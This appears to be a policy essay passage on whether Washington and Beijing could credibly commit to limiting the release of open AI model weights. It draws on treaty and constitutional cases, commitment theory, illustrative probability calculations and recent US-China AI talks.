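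A treaty might not have lasted either. Presidents have long claimed the power to leave treaties without asking the Senate, and courts have avoided deciding whether they have it. Iran used a 1955 friendship treaty, which the Senate had approved, to sue over the restored sanctions. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ordered the United States to exempt some humanitarian goods from the sanctions. The Trump administration announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

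The US exit was clearly due to unwillingness, because the federal government could have kept issuing waivers indefinitely. Inability had been a smaller problem while Obama was still keeping the deal, since Washington could permit European banks to do business with Iran but couldn't make them do it. Secretary of State John Kerry met bankers in London in May 2016 to reassure them, but many large banks still stayed away, partly because they feared other US sanctions.

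No evidence can show whether the Iran deal would have survived in a stronger legal form, because a president determined to leave might have accepted more political damage to do so. The case does show that one president's promise may last only until the next takes office. That would be a serious problem for Beijing if it were asked to hold back its own developers for a decade in exchange for such a promise.

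### Medellín v. Texas: a promise the president could not carry out

José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was sentenced to death in Texas for murder. The authorities had not told him that he had a right to ask the Mexican consulate for help. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969, gave him that right. Mexico took his case and others to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In its 2004 Avena judgment, the court ruled that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans.

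Texas courts refused to reconsider Medellín's case because he had raised the complaint too late under state rules. In February 2005 Bush sent his attorney general a memorandum saying that the United States would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision" of the International Court of Justice. Texas's highest criminal court held that neither the international court's judgment nor the memorandum overrode state law.

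The Supreme Court ruled for Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* in March 2008, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the United States owed Mexico a duty under international law, but a treaty is not automatically law that American courts must apply. Either Congress has to pass a statute to carry it out, or the treaty has to show that it was meant to take effect without one.

The relevant treaties did neither. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions. Roberts read that phrase as a promise that the political branches would act later. The Charter's only remedy for noncompliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

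Bush's memorandum could not make the treaty domestic law, because making law is the job of Congress. The justices also held that a treaty of this kind implicitly forbids the president to make it domestic law on his own, since the Senate approved it on the understanding that it would not have that force. Bush could still try to comply with the treaty by other lawful means, such as persuading Texas to cooperate.

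Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, although the ICJ had called on the United States in July to prevent it. A bill in Congress to carry out the Avena judgment did not pass. In 2004, however, Oklahoma's governor had spared another of the 51 men and cited the ICJ's ruling among his reasons. The ICJ's judgment could therefore have an effect where state officials were willing to follow it.

Bush seems to have wanted to keep this promise but been unable to. His solicitor general argued on Medellín's side against Texas, the state Bush had once governed. Bush withdrew in March 2005 from the agreement that had let the ICJ hear such cases, so he was evidently more willing to comply with the existing judgment than to invite new ones. Congress could have helped but didn't. The failure of one bill doesn't show whether members opposed compliance or just ran out of time.

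Under the ruling, a president's promise to another country does not automatically become an order that Americans must obey. Suppose a president promised Xi that no American company would publish the weights of a model above a certain threshold, then sent Meta a memorandum telling it to comply. The memorandum alone would not bind Meta, even if the promise were written into a treaty like the one in Medellín. The president would need a statute that gave him the power, either an existing one, such as the 2018 export control act, or a new one from Congress.

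A release threshold would be easier to enforce than the Avena judgment in one respect. Congress routinely regulates companies directly, whereas Bush was trying to override a state's criminal procedure, over which states have a great deal of independence. The case also leaves open how far a president could stretch an existing statute to keep a promise, because no statute gave Bush power over the Texas courts.

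## Could either government credibly promise a release threshold?

The United States left the Iran deal because a new president wanted to, and it failed to keep a commitment to Mexico because Texas would not cooperate. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam called the first kind of failure voluntary defection and the second involuntary defection. A promise to hold AI developers to a release threshold could fail in both ways. Before holding back its own companies in return, a foreign government would therefore want evidence that the other government was willing to keep the promise and able to make its developers comply.

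Putnam's article describes a leader who bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the legislators, companies and officials at home whose consent the deal needs. The deals those people would accept make up the leader's "win-set". Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will refuse anything more, but it also makes a deal less likely. Nvidia and the other companies that defended open models this summer make the American win-set smaller. They would resist a threshold that covered only a few very dangerous models less than a general limit on model size.

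### Why others doubt a ruler's promises

Having more power can make a government's promises less believable. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, makes this argument about English kings. Seventeenth-century kings sometimes did not repay their loans, as when Charles II suspended payments to his bankers in 1672. Lenders were wary because nobody could make a king pay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and could hold the Crown to its debts. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, because lenders now trusted a ruler who was less free to cheat them.

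Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution. The new constitution may have mattered less than North and Weingast thought, or lenders may have waited to see whether it worked. A new law on weight releases might earn trust just as slowly.

In a 1994 model, James Fearon explained how leaders can make their intentions believable when no constitution restrains them. Two leaders escalate a dispute in public until one backs down or they fight. The one who backs down suffers an audience cost, which is political damage at home that grows as the dispute goes on. A leader who would suffer more from backing down is more believable.

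In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them later if they break their word, such as making a public pledge. They sink costs by spending money up front that they can't recover whatever they do later, for example by moving troops to a border. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, although this raised the risk of war because it made retreat harder.

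A president who persuaded Congress to make forbidden releases a crime would tie the government's hands. China's commerce ministry would incur a sunk cost if it blocked a profitable model before any agreement existed. Blocking that model would be good evidence that Beijing wanted restraint that year, but it would not reduce what Beijing would lose by blocking the next one.

Fearon was writing about threats, and domestic audiences do less to enforce a promise of restraint. Voters may despise a leader who backs down to a rival, but it is much less clear that they would punish one who let a domestic company publish a model the rival wanted kept private.

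### The condition for keeping the promise

A government has a reason to keep its promise if

B < p × (A + R)

where:

- B is what it would gain by allowing a forbidden release, such as business for its companies, influence abroad and no fight with the developer;
- p is the chance that the release comes to light and others hold the government responsible;
- A is the audience cost at home;
- R is what it would lose through the other government's response, including the end of that government's own restraint.

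Suppose that B is 10, A is 3 and R is 12, in any unit. If p is 0.9, breaking the promise costs 13.5 on average, which is more than B, so the government keeps it. If p is 0.6, the average cost is only 9, and the government does better by breaking it.

A forbidden release of model weights would be easy to detect, but it would be harder to establish who was to blame. Officials could say that an employee had leaked the file, that the developer had misjudged the model or that a court had required them to allow the release, and sometimes this would be true. Each believable excuse makes it less likely that the government would be blamed for breaking its promise.

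Beijing would probably gain less from American restraint than Washington would from Chinese restraint. The strongest open models are Chinese, so a halt to American open releases would do little for Beijing. American hosted models are more advanced, but a threshold for publishing weights would not affect them. Beijing would probably want something else in return, such as advanced chips. The other side's restraint also matters less to leaders who expect to leave office before that side can respond.

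If B is negative, the government does not want the release and needs no promise from anyone. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) builds on this idea by recommending "parallel" action, Matt Sheehan's term for each government adopting precautions for its own reasons, without waiting for a concession. Its example is November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither man's policy depended on the other's.

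Parallel action might be enough for a model that could help a terrorist make a contagious pathogen, which would endanger both countries. It would not be enough for a model that was very profitable, or that mainly threatened the other country's computer networks.

### Do democracies keep their promises better?

Brett Ashley Leeds argued in 1999 that democratic leaders can make firmer commitments because voters and legislatures make it politically damaging to break an agreement. The same institutions make it harder for leaders to adjust when circumstances change. Leeds's model predicted that two governments of the same type would cooperate more easily than a democracy and an autocracy. Data on pairs of countries broadly supported this, which is discouraging for Washington and Beijing. In a later study of wartime alliances, Leeds found democracies less likely than other states to violate their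 commitments.

Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) attributes much of the credibility of international agreements to legislatures. When legislators take part in making an agreement, opponents reveal their objections early, and the people who must pass the necessary laws have already accepted it. A president who bypasses Congress saves time but loses the assurance that it will pass those laws.

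Other researchers have found evidence against a democratic advantage. In 2004, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely than other countries to come to an ally's aid in war, and suggested that changing political majorities make a democracy's policies less steady. In 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined data that researchers had used to show that democracies make more believable threats, and found that many of the disputes contained no clear threat. With better data, democracies' threats did not succeed more often than autocracies' did.

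Jessica Weeks had already questioned the assumption that autocrats face no audience costs. Weeks's 2008 article argues that an autocrat does face them if members of the elite can remove the leader and have reason to do so, and if foreigners can see this. Weeks found that in disputes between 1946 and 1999, targets resisted threats and military moves by single-party governments about as often as those by democracies. They resisted more often when the threats and moves came from personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls the offices and the security services.

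Weeks's findings suggest that China's leaders should be fairly believable because the country is a single-party state. But Xi ended presidential term limits in 2018 and has removed many senior officials and generals, so the elite is probably less able to punish him than it was to punish his predecessors.

These studies mostly concern threats, alliances and wars, and they do not support the view that democracies are simply more credible than autocracies. A more useful question for a release threshold is who in each country could punish the government for breaking its promise, and whether they would want to.

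### What Chinese citizens punish

For *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe surveyed ordinary citizens in China in two experiments about territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events. Weiss and Dafoe varied what respondents read about the government's statements and compared how much each group approved of the government's performance.

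Respondents disapproved more when the government did nothing after an explicit threat to use force, which is evidence that an audience cost can exist in an autocracy. But they also approved of vague tough talk that led to nothing, and they were more forgiving of restraint when the government said that success would come later. A Chinese leader can therefore avoid much of the cost through careful wording. A 2018 experimental study by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston also suggested that Chinese leaders could reduce public anger at backing down, for example by citing the harm that a conflict would do to the economy.

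Both studies were about standing up to foreigners, whereas a promise to hold back Chinese AI models would be closer to giving way to them. Many Chinese citizens might see a forbidden release as a national success, in which case A would be negative, making the promise harder to keep. American voters are also unlikely to punish a president for letting Nvidia publish a model. In both countries, most of the incentive to keep the promise would have to come from the other government's response, R, unless the law made the promise difficult to break.

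### What an American promise could rest on

The president can make a promise to Beijing in several forms, which differ in how firmly they bind developers and later presidents:

| Form | Who must agree | Can it bind developers? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The president | No | The president |
| Executive agreement made alone | The president | Only through powers the president already has | The president |
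| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | Only if it takes effect as domestic law or Congress passes a statute | In practice, the president |
| Statute, with or without an international agreement | Both houses of Congress and usually the president | Yes, within the Constitution | Congress, by a new statute |

A believable promise from Washington would probably need a statute as well as an international agreement. The statute would give officials power over developers, and repealing it would take another vote in Congress. Congress approved the main US trade agreements by statute, with simple majorities in both houses. But a bill on AI releases would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster.

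A statute does not bind a president who refuses to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or see the app banned in the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times. A president could just as easily decline to act against a developer that released weights illegally, and Beijing would have no standing to seek enforcement in an American court.

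Congress has sometimes tried to stop presidents from abandoning commitments. A December 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could put the same condition on abandoning a release threshold for model weights, but no court has decided whether such a condition is constitutional.

### Why a treaty cannot remove a constitutional bar

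Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in Reid v. Covert (1957), a treaty with China would not get around the First Amendment, even though the Constitution calls treaties part of "the supreme law of the land". Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England, and a military court without a jury convicted her of murder. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try such cases, and Congress had authorised military trials of civilians who accompanied the forces abroad.

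The Court ruled for Covert six to two. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, reasoned that the government gets its power to make agreements from the Constitution, so no agreement with a foreign nation can give any branch of government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". The other two justices in the majority agreed with the result only for crimes that carried the death penalty.

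Black's rule had four votes in 1957, but a majority later endorsed it in Boos v. Barry (1988), a free speech case. A Washington, D.C., law banned displaying signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they insulted that embassy's government. Defenders argued that the law carried out the country's duty under international law to protect the dignity of diplomats. The Court quoted Reid and struck down the ban, adding that an interest does not become compelling under the First Amendment just because international law recognises it.

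The effect on a release threshold is easiest to follow in steps:

1. A court decides that publishing a certain kind of model is protected speech and that the government has not justified a ban.
2. The president signs a treaty with China that requires the ban, and the Senate approves it.
3. Congress passes a statute to carry out the treaty.
4. A developer challenges the statute, and the court strikes it down for the same reason as before.

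International law would still oblige the United States to keep its promise to China, but officials would have no power to impose the ban. They could do so only if the Constitution were amended or the courts reversed themselves.

Reid matters only if the First Amendment forbids the ban, and courts may well decide that it does not. A treaty would not enlarge the government's powers, but it could help the government win by changing the facts that a judge has to weigh. If China kept to the same threshold, a developer would find it harder to argue that an American ban was pointless because Chinese models would be available anyway.

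### What a Chinese promise could rest on

Beijing faces fewer legal obstacles. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can ratify a treaty, the State Council can issue regulations, and the commerce ministry could turn the thresholds in its draft export catalogue into a limit on open releases. The Communist Party controls all three bodies and the courts. No Chinese court can strike down a national law, so Beijing would break a promise involuntarily mainly if developers disobeyed or employees leaked weights.

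The same freedom makes voluntary defection easy. If the leadership decided that the threshold was hurting Chinese companies, the ministry could raise it or privately tell one developer to go ahead. A competitor or a worried citizen would have almost no way to stop either move. China's Covid-19 policy shows how quickly such a reversal can happen. After nearly three years of lockdowns and mass testing, leaders publicly reaffirmed the policy in November 2022, then abandoned most of it on 7 December.

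Chinese law also leaves room to depart from a treaty. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits the state to carrying out its treaties, but under Article 31 doing so must not harm China's sovereignty, national security or public interests, and the leadership decides what those interests are.

Xi can, however, offer some continuity. He has led China since 2012 and has no term limit, so he might still be in power two or three American presidents after making a promise. China's 2019 ban on fentanyl-type drugs has also lasted through bad periods in its relations with the United States. A promise from Xi would depend heavily on his interests and health, but for a few years that may be less risky than depending on an American election.

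Beijing also could not hide a reversal for long. If it privately exempted a developer, the release would become public as soon as the developer uploaded the weights, though Washington might still be unable to tell whether Beijing had allowed the release or the developer had disobeyed.

### How small risks add up

A release threshold would be hard to keep, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has ten developers able to make a forbidden release, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year, by choice, mistake or leak. If the chances are independent, the probability that none does so in a given year is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. Over five years it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

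The government may also drop the ban or lose it in court. If the yearly chance of that is r, each of n developers has a yearly chance q of a forbidden release, and the risks are independent, the promise survives a year with probability (1 − r)(1 − q)ⁿ. All the inputs below are illustrative, not estimates:

| Case | n | q | r | Survives one year | Survives five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 2% | 0% | 82% | 36% |
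| China, by ministry order | 12 | 1% | 10% | 80% | 32% |
| United States, by statute | 10 | 2% | 5% | 78% | 28% |
| United States, by presidential request | 10 | 10% | 20% | 28% | Under 1% |

The Chinese row assumes that companies comply more reliably than they would under an American statute, but that the government changes its policy more often. The results for these two rows are close, so a small change in the assumptions would reverse their order. The last row is much worse because every developer is free to refuse a request.

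In either country, the chance of a forbidden release grows quickly with the number of developers and years. For a 90 per cent chance of no such release in five years, ten developers would each need a yearly risk of about 0.2 per cent, even if the government never wavered. This calculation again assumes that the risks are independent, which is somewhat pessimistic. The result also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. If only two developers could train a model above it, each could have a yearly risk of about 1 per cent for the same 90 per cent chance.

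### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

The two governments have not promised each other anything about open weights, at least in public. They barely discussed AI officially in 2025. The last official dialogue before this year's was in May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi mentioned AI only as one of several subjects on which they could cooperate. Washington was also encouraging open models at home. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan described them as having "geostrategic value", as MacCarthy and Schonander note.

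The governments have come closest to the subject at the Beijing summit in May 2026, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way to give such actors the model, so a strict protocol would have to limit open releases, though that conclusion does not appear in any published text.

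By September, American officials were considering something looser than a release threshold. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cites a source who said that Washington had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-driven cyberattacks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese side doubted that the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. A blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits apply equally to both countries' models. Yet China had also just signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement among G20 members that discourages rules made specifically for AI.

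Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then met in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue. On 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

The summit produced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither announcement mentions open models, and the full list of results that China's foreign ministry published contains no limit on releases.

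Both sides have since talked about going a little further. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be useful for a threshold, but exchanging them would not commit either government to act on a bad result.

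At the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This suggests Washington would rather stay ahead of such models than negotiate over their release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

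MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks could usefully cover ways to make open models more secure, but they advise Washington not to press China to restrict such models. They expect Beijing to see that pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies, and they would consider release restrictions only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust. The drawback of waiting is that developers will keep publishing weights in the meantime.

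### What would make each promise more believable

Washington could settle its largest legal doubt, whether American courts would uphold a release threshold, before it promised anything. The TikTok law sent all challenges straight to one appeals court, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after the law was signed. If Congress passed a release threshold with a similar provision, the president could wait for the courts to uphold it before negotiating, and Beijing would know that the ban had survived legal challenge.

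The statute could also make it harder for officials to quietly ignore a violation. It might require the testing agency to publish each decision and to report any release of a forbidden model to Congress within days, along with what officials had done about it. These duties would not force a president to act, but they would raise p and perhaps A.

A record of enforcement would do more than a published rule to make Beijing's promise credible. The National People's Congress could write the threshold into law, and the ministry could exclude models above it from the promised automatic licence. Foreigners would still wonder whether officials would apply the rule to a favoured company. The best evidence would be a public decision, with reasons, to refuse a licence to a company such as Alibaba or Moonshot, at great cost to the company. Several refusals over a few years would be more convincing, because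 a single one might be meant for show.

The two governments would also need a common test. The US benchmark for hacking ability is classified, so Beijing could not check whether an American model had passed it. The two governments could agree on what a model must not be able to do and how to measure it, and each could keep some test questions secret so that developers could not train for them. OpenAI and Anthropic might support this. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council in September for systems that let governments verify each other's commitments.

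An agreement should also specify what happens after a forbidden release, because otherwise a leak by one angry employee could end it. The responsible government could have a few days to notify the other through the new incident channel, order platforms to remove the files and open an investigation that the other side could follow. A government that did this promptly after a leak could reasonably claim that it had kept its word.

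Retaliation has to hurt the offender without making the danger worse. Answering one dangerous release with another would harm both countries, so the response would have to involve trade or technology. Chips are the obvious candidate, since Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests, but MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for limits on open models. Looser controls may also be worth less to Beijing than Xi's request suggests. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy.

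Regular meetings would help officials resolve disputes before they became accusations. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum with a narrow scope, informed by the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. Those talks began in 1998 and have survived several crises, but China cancelled them in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024. An AI forum could stop in the same way just when the governments needed it.

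The two governments could start with a smaller, one-year promise not to allow the release of any model that gives novices substantial help in making a contagious pathogen, and renew it if it held. Neither government has much to gain from the release of such a model, few developers could release one, and a year is short enough for the same leaders to still be in office at the end.
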